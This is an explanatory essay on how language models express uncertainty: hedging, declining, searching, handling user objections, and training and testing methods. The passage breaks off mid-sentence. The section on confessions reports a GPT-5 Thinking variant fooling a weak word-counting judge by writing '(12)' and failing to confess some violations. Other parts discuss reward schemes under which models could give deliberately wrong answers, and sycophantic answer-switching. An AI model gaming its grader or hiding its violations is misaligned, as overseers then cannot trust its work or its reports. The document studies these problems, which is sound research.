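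The table counts declining as harmless, but someone who gets no answer may guess or turn to a worse source. Askell and colleagues similarly write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'".

Declining is better when people will act on an answer however the model words it. A parent with a feverish child may read "I think it's 10 ml" and give that dose without noticing the "I think". If the penalty for a hedged error is 5.4 instead of 0.4, hedging is better than declining only when the model is more than 90% sure. Below that, the model should say that it can't give a reliable dose and tell the parent to check the label or call a pharmacist.

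A model that declines to answer can still help by suggesting where to find the answer. If its ten guesses at an obscure person's birth year are scattered over thirty years, it could reply, "I don't know when she was born. The parish register would be a good place to look." A model should attempt a problem before giving up. In an example with a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI counts "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, but an honest report of failed attempts as only a minor fault.

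Many tests of AI models reward guessing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, most benchmarks score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". When GPT-3.5 paraphrased questions before answering them, for example, it gave slightly more correct answers but many more wrong ones. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would record an improvement, even though the model's average payoff from asserting all its answers fell from −0.70 to −1.24.

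### Do users want hedges?

Some people object that users prefer confident answers, so a company whose model hedges will lose customers to one whose model doesn't. Some evidence suggests that unnecessary caveats annoy people. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce them, and said the changes reflected user feedback. But the same update reduced "overly declarative phrasing", so the feedback doesn't show that people want a model to sound sure when it isn't. People comparing two replies may also choose the confident one because they usually can't see which is wrong.

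The objection is stronger if people get little value from hedged answers. If a hedged right answer is worth 0.2 instead of 0.6 and the other payoffs stay the same, hedging is never the best choice. The model should then assert an answer when its chance of being right is above 67% and decline when it is below. The case for hedging therefore depends on whether people can use an answer they know to be doubtful. A student who can look up a date in a library can use one, and so can someone who needs a guess for a pub quiz, where a mistake does almost no harm.

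Another objection, that constant hedging carries no information, is correct and is a reason to hedge selectively. Suppose a model is 95% sure of half its answers and 50% sure of the rest, and both figures are accurate. If a confident error scores −2, the model averages 0.18 per question by asserting everything, 0.33 by hedging everything, and 0.48 by asserting the surer half and hedging the rest. Even the 0.33 depends on readers taking the hedges seriously. If they learn to ignore a "probably" on every answer, they will treat the answers as assertions and the average will fall to 0.18.

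Training a model to hedge everything could plausibly also make it care more about covering itself than about the user. Askell and colleagues worry that this could happen to Claude if it learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't help the person.

In a longer answer, the hedge should be next to the claim it applies to. A model could write: "Douglass escaped from slavery in 1838. He was probably born in 1818." A general warning at the end that some details may be wrong would cast doubt on the escape too, and the reader wouldn't know which date to check.

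### When to name both answers

A model should give both answers when each is right under some reading of the question. For example, if asked when Newton was born, it could reply, "Newton was born on 25 December 1642 in the calendar England used then, which is 4 January 1643 in the modern calendar." This reply needs no hedge because the model is sure of both dates. If it knows both dates but not why they differ, it should give them without inventing an explanation.

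The model should also state both conflicting answers when the user can find out which is right. Suppose a programmer asks how long a program waits before timing out a connection, and the model has learned two default values. It could reply, "I have learned both 30 and 60 seconds as the default, and it may depend on the version. Your settings file will show which one applies." A hedge such as "It's probably 30 seconds" wouldn't tell the programmer that the value might be 60.

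Whether the model should name both answers depends largely on whether the user can check them. Suppose one of two answers is certainly right, and the model puts 63% on one and 37% on the other. Naming both might be worth 0.5 to a user who can check and 0.1 to a user who can't, while giving the likelier answer with a hedge is worth 0.23 to either. The model should therefore name both for the user who can check and give the hedged answer to the user who can't. If the choice has serious consequences, it should name both even for a user who can't check, because that user may decide to wait or find someone who knows.

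A single hedge is enough when no one alternative stands out. Suppose a model gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened in six of ten samples, and four different years in the other four. Listing all five years would suggest a dispute that probably doesn't exist, so the model could write "The bridge probably opened in 1931." A single hedge is also enough when a competing answer is very unlikely and a mistake would do little harm.

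A less specific answer is best when it is true under both accounts and precise enough for the user's purpose. If someone asks how old Douglass was when he published his first autobiography in 1845, the model can say he was in his late twenties. That is correct whether he was born in 1817 or 1818, so the model can assert it even if it is only 63% sure of the year. OpenAI recommends ranges and round numbers for uncertain quantities. It accepts "over 100 species" as an answer about extinctions in the last ice age, but not an unsupported figure of 127. It also tells models to leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need.

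Averaging two conflicting answers produces a new answer that is just as specific. News reports gave both 78 and 80 votes in favour in New Zealand's parliament, so "about 80" is compatible with both reports, but 79 contradicts them. A range can also be too wide to be useful. If a model has learned both 1817 and 1871 for the same event, "in the nineteenth century" is true, but giving both years would be more helpful.

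The wording should also make clear whether sources disagree or only the model's own answers do. Inconsistent answers about a year don't show that historians disagree about it. Unless the model has confirmed a dispute or clearly remembers one, it should say something like "I'm unsure whether it was 1817 or 1818" rather than "Historians disagree about the year". Otherwise the user may repeat a dispute that doesn't exist.

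### Checking a source

A model that can search the web or consult a database can often check its answer instead of hedging or declining. OpenAI tells models to look in the context and trusted outside sources before asking the user for missing information. Searching takes time and sometimes money, so it is most worthwhile when the model is unsure or a mistake would have serious consequences.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a confident error scores −2, and a search would raise the chance of a right answer to 97%. Asserting the answer after the search would then score 0.91 on average, before subtracting any penalty for searching. A model with a confidence of 0.63 would score 0.23 by hedging without a search, so searching gains it 0.68. At a confidence of 0.9, it would score 0.70 by asserting without a search, so searching gains it only 0.21. If the model measured its confidence on only one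 wording of the question, it might skip a search that it needed.

A model should search for some kinds of question however confident it is, because it can be consistently wrong. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, OpenAI wants the model to look it up, and counts a figure from memory as a violation because it is probably out of date. Legal deadlines and drug interactions are also worth checking every time, because the rules can change and mistakes can do serious harm.

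An internal conflict can make the search more effective, because it gives the model specific answers to compare. The model should begin with a neutral query, such as "Frederick Douglass date of birth", because a search for "Frederick Douglass born 1818" is likely to find pages that give 1818, whether or not they are right. If the results disagree, the model should trace each date to its source instead of counting pages, since many pages copy each other. It also has to avoid accepting a result because it comes first, a bias researchers have found in several models.

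After checking, the model should say what it found and where, for example, "The archive's catalogue gives 1818." It usually doesn't need to mention that it was unsure, because the source is better evidence than its memory. But if the source contradicts something the model was sure of, the model should mention the disagreement, because the source may contain a misprint or be about a different person. A model without a search tool should never imply that it has checked.

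### Asking the user

A clarifying question helps only if the user is likely to know the answer. Someone who asks when Douglass was born can't tell the model whether it was 1817 or 1818. But a user may well know which Rochester they mean or which version of a program they have.

Stating an assumption is often quicker than asking the user a question. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to change the answer if the user meant another city. But when a user asks for the Giants' roster, the model should ask which team, or use what it knows about the user, because three well-known teams share the name. For Newton's birthday, the model doesn't need to ask which calendar the user wants, since giving both dates is quicker.

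Asking matters more when a wrong guess could hurt someone. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name on the label. Guessing that the pill is ibuprofen is a violation, and so is just refusing to answer.

### When the user disagrees

Inconsistent knowledge makes it easy for a model to change its answer when a user objects. If the model has learned both 1817 and 1818 and the user disputes 1818, it can present 1817 as a correction. The user may then think they have caught a mistake, even though the model is no more confident in 1817 than it was in 1818.

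OpenAI tells models not to change their position solely to agree with the user. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 version of the rulebook also tells them not to say what they think people want to hear. But a model shouldn't ignore objections, because the user may know something it doesn't. How much it should change its position depends on how sure it was and how informative the objection is.

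Suppose a user replies, "I thought it was 1817." Suppose also that users would say this 80% of the time if 1817 were right and 30% of the time if 1818 were right. By Bayes' rule, a model that was 60% sure of 1818 and gave 1817 the other 40% should now put this much on 1817:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.64

The model should therefore change its best answer but still hedge. A model that was 95% sure of 1818 before the objection should keep that answer and lower its confidence to about 88%. Whether an objection is a good reason to change an answer therefore depends partly on how confident the model already was.

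"Are you sure?" is usually weaker evidence, because it doesn't favour a particular year and people often ask it out of habit. The model should treat it as a request to check or to explain how sure it is. It could reply, "Not completely. I think it was 1818, but I have also learned 1817." If the user repeats an objection without adding anything new, the model shouldn't adjust its answer or its confidence any further, since it has already taken that objection into account.

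A user who quotes a document has given the model real evidence, and the model should say it is relying on that document: "If the record you're reading gives 1817, that is better evidence than my memory." This also tells the user that the answer now depends on whether they read the record correctly.

### Agents that lose the doubt

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often without anyone reading each one. Doubts it expresses at the start can be lost in later steps. Suppose a museum uses several agents to prepare an exhibition. A research agent writes that Douglass was "probably born in 1818, possibly 1817". A second agent enters 1818 in a spreadsheet, because the birth-year column accepts only a number. A third uses the spreadsheet to write a wall panel that gives 1818 as a fact, so visitors never learn of the doubt, even though none of the agents made anything up.

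Models often leave out doubt because the output format has no place for it. OpenAI notes that when a program uses a model's output, the model typically has to follow a precise format. If the output is a spreadsheet, the developer could add columns for the rival answer, the model's confidence and whether anyone has checked the fact. Numerical probabilities are better than hedges here, because a program can compare 0.63 with a threshold but would need a rule for interpreting "probably".

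Doubt also builds up when a conclusion depends on several facts. If an agent relies on five independent facts and is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the penalty for a confident error is 2, the agent could reasonably assert each fact separately, but it should hedge a conclusion that needs all five. The later agents can't work this out if they receive the facts without the confidence figures.

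A saved guess can later be mistaken for evidence. Suppose an agent writes "Douglass, born 1818" in its notes from memory, and another agent finds the note a month later. The second agent may take it as independent confirmation of its own memory, although both came from the same model. To prevent this, agents should label each fact with its source, such as "from memory, not checked" or the name of a document.

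Actions are harder to qualify than statements, because an agent either sends a payment or doesn't. The closest it can come to hedging is to take a step it can undo, such as saving the payment as a draft, or to ask for confirmation. OpenAI asks models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the user's time, and gives the example of a text meant for a spouse that goes to an ex. When an agent asks for confirmation, it should state the conflict that made it stop. A user may quickly say yes to "Shall I pay the invoice?", while "I have two account numbers for this supplier. Which one is current?" gives the user a reason to check before the agent sends any money.

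## Training models to report their uncertainty

A language model learns to hedge from its training text, but the people who wrote that text hedged for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's probabilities can reflect knowledge that its wording doesn't. The researchers trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, then measured its perplexity on descriptions of 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. Perplexity is higher when a model gives a text less probability, and it was 2.4 times as high for the invented events. Yet the model used phrases such as "it is not known" at a rate of 8.3% on familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. This is probably because officials in the old texts wrote "this foolish minister does not know" out of etiquette and then gave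 a detailed answer.

Those two rates come from snapshots of a single training run, so the difference between them is weak evidence. But seven other models, in English and Japanese, also failed to express doubt when they should have. All eight had under 1.6 billion parameters. A much larger model is trained on far more text in which people sincerely admit ignorance, so it might do better. However, Yona and colleagues also report that models rarely express doubt before developers train them to.

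Later training tends to make models more overconfident. After the main phase of training, developers usually adjust a model towards replies that people preferred. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that this preference data is biased against hedged text. According to Yona and colleagues, preference training also concentrates a model's probability on its most likely answers. Suppose a model gives 1818 as Frederick Douglass's birth year 60% of the time and 1817 the other 40%, and preference training triples the gap between their logits. The split becomes 77–23, although the training added no information about Douglass. Better hedging can't fully correct this, because the samples themselves now overstate the model's original confidence.

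### Matching hedges to samples

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, build training examples from a model's own answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question, without adjusting the model's probabilities.
2. For each answer, use a second model to find the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
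3. Look up the hedge for that share in a table based on research into how people understand such phrases. Above 90% is "certain", 55–70% is "likely", 30–40% is "somewhat doubtful", and 10% or less is "impossible".
4. Have another language model work the hedge into the answer, or simply add a sentence such as "It is likely."
5. Fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

If six of the ten answers about Douglass give 1818 and four give 1817, each 1818 answer agrees with five of the other nine, or 56%, so it becomes "It is likely that Douglass was born in 1818." Each 1817 answer agrees with three of the other nine, or 33%, so it becomes "somewhat doubtful". All ten go into the training data, so the tuned model should still give 1817 about four times in ten, but with more doubt. This method doesn't require knowing which year is right.

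The team trained three models on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of hard factual questions. In OLMo2 13B, cMFG (the score for how well decisiveness matches intrinsic confidence) rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Prompting the untrained model to hedge raised the score only to 0.58. The tuned model also improved on two other question sets, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. These scores are barely above the 0.75 that a model could get by calling every answer 50–50, but the tuned model used the full range of hedges.

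Accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set and how the team added the hedges. The drop looks larger when the tuned model is compared with the untrained model prompted to hedge. The untrained model answered 48.0% of Natural Questions correctly, and the tuned model 41.4%. That comparison slightly favours the untrained model, because the scoring accepted any reply that contained the right name and longer replies are more likely to include it.

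A bigger problem is that the hedges can mislead readers. The tuned model rated 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell did. A reader would take that as evidence against Michell, when the model only lacks the information. "I don't know" would be clearer. The method also hedges each answer separately, so it doesn't teach a model that has learned two birth years to give both in one reply.

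### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts instead of giving it examples to copy. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better replies more likely. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all the replies to that prompt.

Liu and colleagues, who introduced the cMFG* score, use it to train models to write a confidence figure after every sentence. The main reward is for figures that match the model's intrinsic confidence. The other rewards are for correct answers, for confidence that matches whether the answer is correct, and for following the format. The model writes 32 replies to each question for training, and the team also uses them to estimate its intrinsic confidence.

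Their addition, which they call metacognitive feedback, is to ask the model how faithful its reply was. The actual faithfulness F is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of the measured confidence. The accuracy of the model's self-judgement is

Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

When a reply is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose two replies are completely faithful and each has a faithfulness advantage of 0.2. If the model predicts 0.9 for the first, Z is 0.99 and the advantage becomes 0.40. If it predicts 0.2 for the second, Z is 0.36 and the advantage becomes 0.27, so training reinforces the first reply more. Replies with below-average faithfulness don't get this multiplier, so a model can't make up for an unfaithful reply by judging it accurately.

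The table shows the average cMFG* over ten datasets, then accuracy.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 / 31% | 0.54 / 55% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 / 31% | 0.67 / 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgement | 0.77 / 40% | 0.51 / 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with self-judgement | 0.84 / 41% | 0.83 / 57% |

The paper's gain of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen3-8B, while Llama gained 9%. Without self-judgement, Qwen3-8B reached 0.75 on PopQA, the dataset it trained on, but did badly on several others. So self-judgement mainly helped Qwen3-8B carry its training over to other tasks.

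That benefit is hard to measure, because the other tasks weren't entirely new to the models. Before the reinforcement learning, the team taught them the output format using 200 questions from each of the ten evaluation tasks, with the measured confidence already filled in. This earlier exposure can't fully explain the benefit, though, if the version without self-judgement had the same preparation and still generalised poorly.

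The choice of training questions mattered too. The team had each model rate how well its words matched its confidence, then trained it on the 1,000 highest-rated and 1,000 lowest-rated questions. When trained on randomly chosen questions instead, Qwen3-8B still reached a cMFG* of 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. That drop is so large that an unstable training run may explain it as much as the choice of questions does.

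A separate model then turns the confidence figures into hedges, which barely changes the scores. Human judges preferred the results to those of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in at least 95% of comparisons on naturalness, helpfulness, variety and fit to the context. Because this step is separate, a developer can also change the wording for doctors or schoolchildren without retraining the model.

### Why truthful confidence earns the most

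A developer can instead reward confidence that matches the truth. Training for reasoning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so guessing never costs anything. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

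Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most by stating the true probability. Since p² grows with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose 1818 has a 60% chance of being right and 1817 a 40% chance.

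| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1818 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 1818 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 1818 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 1817 | 40% | 0.16 |
| A year the model knows is wrong | 0% | 0 |

Without the point for a correct answer, the last row would score best. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would have no penalty, while an honest "1818, 60%" would average −0.24. Damani and colleagues warn that training on the penalty alone can teach models to give such deliberately wrong answers.

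A common alternative penalty uses the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With that penalty, "1818, 60%" averages −0.07 even with the point for correctness, so the deliberate error again scores higher. Damani and colleagues prove that penalties with an upper limit, such as the Brier score, can avoid this problem.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table shows accuracy, calibration error and AUROC.

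| | HotpotQA | Average of six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

After training for correctness alone, the model scored as if it had written 100% after every answer. It was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, with a calibration error of 0.37, and on 46% of questions in the other datasets, with a calibration error of 0.46. Training with the Brier reward largely corrected this overconfidence on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The AUROC was still a modest 0.69, so the model's stated confidence roughly matched how often it was wrong but was much less reliable for telling which answers were wrong.

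In the main version, the model also reasons about its uncertainty before giving a figure for it. Skipping this step more than halved the length of its replies and raised its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since asking the model trained for correctness alone to reason in the same way only lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

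The Brier reward scores one answer at a time, so it does not stop a model from giving 1818 with 70% confidence in one reply and 1817 with 60% in the next. Damani and colleagues checked for this by adding up a model's average confidence in each of its competing answers, which should total no more than 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA and higher on other datasets, though not as high as after training for correctness alone. To discourage such conflicts, a developer could penalise totals above 100% directly.

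This training also needs an answer key. The team counted a HotpotQA answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly. Under that rule, a key that lists only one of Newton's two birth dates would train a model to doubt the other.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

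They compare this with a two-level reward that gives −1 for anything except a right answer. Suppose a model writes several replies to a question it can't answer, and each is either wrong or "I don't know". With two levels, every reply gets −1, so the model learns nothing. If one of the replies happens to be right, declining scores below average. Training can therefore only make declining rarer, and in their experiments it soon almost disappeared. With three levels, declining scores higher than a wrong answer and lower than a right one.

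They also tested fixed labels. They asked the model each training question 256 times and, if it never answered correctly, trained it to reply "I don't know". The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B answering from memory, averaged over four sets of questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Fixed "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
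| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

Training on the fixed labels made Llama decline more often, but it did not learn which questions to decline. The fixed labels worked better for Qwen2.5-7B, raising the share of its attempts that were correct from 27% to 46%. The three-level reward raised that share to 59% and left nearly twice as many correct answers as the fixed labels did.

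Three-level rewards don't always work this well. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c between 0 and 1 for a safe fallback, such as declining. (Wei and colleagues' rewards are equivalent to a c of 0.5.) In a maze task, every value of c they tried from 0.3 upwards soon made the program take the fallback every time. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, did the same on mathematics problems with c at 0.4.

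The trap is that a model that almost always declines has almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues escape it by maximising a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training pushes hard to make success more common. For example, a simple model with one logit for each outcome might decline 98% of the time, succeed 1% and fail 1%. With c at 0.4, the push towards success is about 0.006 with the ordinary reward and 0.59 with the new formula, roughly a hundred times as strong.

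The logarithms can also lead the model to choose at random whether to attempt a problem. Suppose c is 0.8 and every attempt has a 40% chance of success. Under the original rewards, the model should always decline. But the new formula is highest when the model attempts the problem a third of the time, so if two users ask the same question, one could get an answer and the other a refusal by chance.

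The method still did well in practice. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several values of c at once, each paired with an instruction such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. Since the model can't have solved more than 20.9% of the problems originally, it lost about 15% or more of its right answers. The method also beat a version trained with the Brier reward that declined to answer whenever its stated confidence was below a threshold. Although the training used only mathematics, the cautious instructions made the model better at declining unanswerable questions in subjects such as history and medicine.

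None of these rewards distinguishes a hedged answer from an unhedged one. Under Wei and colleagues' scheme, a model that is 60% sure of 1818 should state it outright, and one that is 45% sure should not answer, although "probably 1818, possibly 1817" would be more useful in both cases. A developer could add separate rewards for hedged answers, like those used earlier for right and wrong hedges, but would then need a reliable way to recognise a hedge.

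### Training models to confess

A model can also report problems separately from its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that Joglekar and colleagues tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it receives a request for a "confession" that states which instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and what it was unsure about. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating on a task keeps the reward it got by cheating.

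In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it failed to confess a higher share of its violations.

In another experiment, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. Its confessions still grew more accurate during training, even though the same judge scored them. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that admitting a trick is easier than defending a lie because the model can point to the evidence.

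This argument assumes that the model knows what it did wrong. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as the model not realising that it had made a mistake. Most factual errors are also mistakes that the model doesn't realise it has made. Yona and colleagues cite the same work by Joglekar and colleagues as evidence that learning to confess deliberate violations doesn't carry over to hallucinations, since a model can't report an error that it has no internal sign of. OpenAI does list hallucination among the behaviours it tested, but the 4.4% is an average over all of them.

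Internal conflicts may be easier to confess than plain errors. The confession has a section for "uncertainties and conflicts", where a model could write that it had considered both 1817 and 1818. A judge can check this if both years appear in the model's written reasoning. But a judge that reads only one conversation can't tell that the confession omits a conflict if 1817 appears only in other samples, or only in German. A developer could solve this by showing the judge the other samples too.

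### Labels that go out of date

Yona and colleagues describe a problem with teaching uncertainty from fixed examples, which they call the "Bootstrapping Paradox". The right hedge depends on what the model knows, and training changes what it knows. Suppose a developer labels 1818 "likely" as Douglass's birth year because the model gives that answer 60% of the time, and later training on a biography raises that to 95%. The old label now trains the model to hedge on something it has learned. The reverse can happen if other training weakens the model's knowledge of a fact that the examples label "certain".

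Faithful Uncertainty Tuning carries this risk because it measures confidence once, before training begins. Eikema and colleagues found that the answer distribution changed very little during their short training run, so their labels probably stayed accurate. The risk is greater for a company that collects labeled examples once and reuses them for each new model.

Reinforcement learning keeps the training signal up to date while it lasts. Liu and colleagues estimate confidence from replies the current model has just written, and the rewards used by Damani, Wei, Arora and their colleagues also score current answers. But if developers later add new facts or more preference training, the model's hedging can stop matching what it knows. It therefore makes sense to train for uncertainty last, and to measure after every update how well the model's stated confidence matches its knowledge.

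### When consistency hides an error

Training can also make a model's answers consistent without making them correct. Suppose a model answers 1817 in 60% of samples and 1818 in 40%, and 1818 is correct. If training rewards the more common answer, the model will learn to give 1817 every time. Its intrinsic confidence in the wrong year will rise to 100%, and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would then label that year "certain". Training will also have removed the disagreement between samples, which was the only sign of the error visible without checking a source.

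Direct consistency optimisation had a similar effect on OLMo-2, more than doubling the share of facts that the model got wrong in all 12 languages. Rewards based on a model's own confidence may carry a related risk. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which such rewards helped at first but worsened performance as training continued.

A model could earn a perfect faithfulness reward by always giving the same answer to a question and always sounding certain, because reinforcement learning can change its answers as well as its wording. Liu and colleagues' extra rewards for accuracy and calibration discourage this, and their models don't seem to have done it. After training, Llama was right 41% of the time. If it had also given the same answer to each question every time, the average squared gap between its intrinsic confidence and the truth would have been about 0.59, but the measured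 figure was 0.26.

Consistency training is safer when the target answer comes from a reliable source instead of a majority of the model's own answers. Before training, a developer should also save the model's answers to the same question in different wordings and languages. Where those answers disagree, someone can look up the fact. If the sources disagree too, the model should learn to give both accounts.

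### Training on disagreement between wordings or languages

None of the methods described here trains a model to report that its answers differ between wordings or languages. Eikema and colleagues measure agreement among replies to a single prompt, as do Liu and colleagues. The methods that reward correct answers don't measure agreement. Von Rad and colleagues compare languages in their multilingual training, but they do so to remove the differences.

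Extending Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would be simple in principle. A developer would sample ten answers to each of several checked paraphrases and translations of a question, instead of ten answers to a single wording. In the earlier example with three wordings, the first wording alone gave answer A 90% of the time, which the method would label "very likely". The pooled figure for all three was 63%, which it would label "likely".

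The change would matter most for a model that is 95% sure of A in English and 95% sure of an incompatible B in German. The current method would train this model to call both answers "certain". Pooling the English and German answers would give each a share of about 50%, so the model would learn to call both "possible". Training the model to name both answers would be better still.

A paraphrase that accidentally changes the question could teach the model to doubt a fact it knows. A harder problem is that the trained model would have to decide how to hedge from the English question alone, and its activations might contain no trace of the German answer. It could then learn only that its answers about some kinds of fact, such as people's occupations, tend to differ between languages, and hedge on all of them. For an important question, it may be more reliable to have the model first answer in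 a second language as well and compare the two answers before it replies.

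## Testing whether a report reflects the model's internal state

A model can learn to hedge at the right times without detecting its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that follows the rule "always hedge when the prompt contains rare entities". Suppose half the questions in a test are about obscure people and half are about famous ones, and the model is unsure about 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. If it hedged about every obscure person and no famous one, its hedging would match its actual confidence on 85% of the questions, and it would receive much of the faithfulness reward that Liu and colleagues use in training.

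The rule fails for Frederick Douglass, who is famous but has two birth years in the sources. It would also make the model keep hedging about an obscure person after it had learned the facts.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its own state introspective:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description would change if the state changed.
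- Internality: the model doesn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers something about its state, such as that a thought is unusual, before putting it into words.

A model that hedges whenever a name is rare can hedge accurately, but its hedges aren't grounded in its internal state. Users mainly need reports to be accurate and grounded. A model that drafted ten answers and reported that they disagreed would help users just as much as one that detected the disagreement directly.

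### Predicting its own behaviour

An outside observer could also learn that a model is bad at obscure birth dates. But if the model has access to its own internal state, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has studied that behaviour.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own replies, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. They then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples. On new kinds of prompt, and without any written reasoning, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. When the models swapped roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama, so the advantage didn't come from one model being more capable.

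Two further results are relevant to reporting uncertainty. Llama's training examples gave only its most likely reply, yet on one task it also learned to estimate how likely its other replies were. Its average error was 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour. Training GPT-4o to imitate some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers also changed its behaviour on other prompts. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had told it about the change.

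The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. Models couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. This task is probably the most relevant to internal conflicts, because they make it easier for a model to change its answer.

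Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself better than another model does only because the other model is so different. They tested 21 open models, including copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. For pairs of sentences, they measured which one a model gave more probability, then asked it which was better English. If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. They didn't, and the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result.

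These findings don't contradict each other, because Song and colleagues didn't train the models to predict themselves. Training may create an ability that models otherwise lack. A stricter version of the first experiment would compare the model's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model trained to predict it. But the second model may have learned the same conflicting facts, and could then predict the first model's uncertainty from its own.

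### Predicting errors from activations

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using activations instead of written predictions. They asked Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B questions from three factual datasets and two mathematics datasets. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using activations from the end of the question. To predict whether Llama would be correct, for example, one probe used Llama's own activations, while others used those of Gemma, Qwen or a model that turns text into numbers for search, given the same question.

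Over all the questions, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its errors better than other models' activations did. Gemma's activations had a slight advantage on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors. This suggests that Gemma simply represented the questions better.

The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a signal in Gemma that it was about to answer correctly would usually predict that Llama would too. To remove this overlap, they scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, a model's own activations did better in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three datasets) but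 had no advantage in mathematics.

The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%, which is not a gain of five percentage points. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC:

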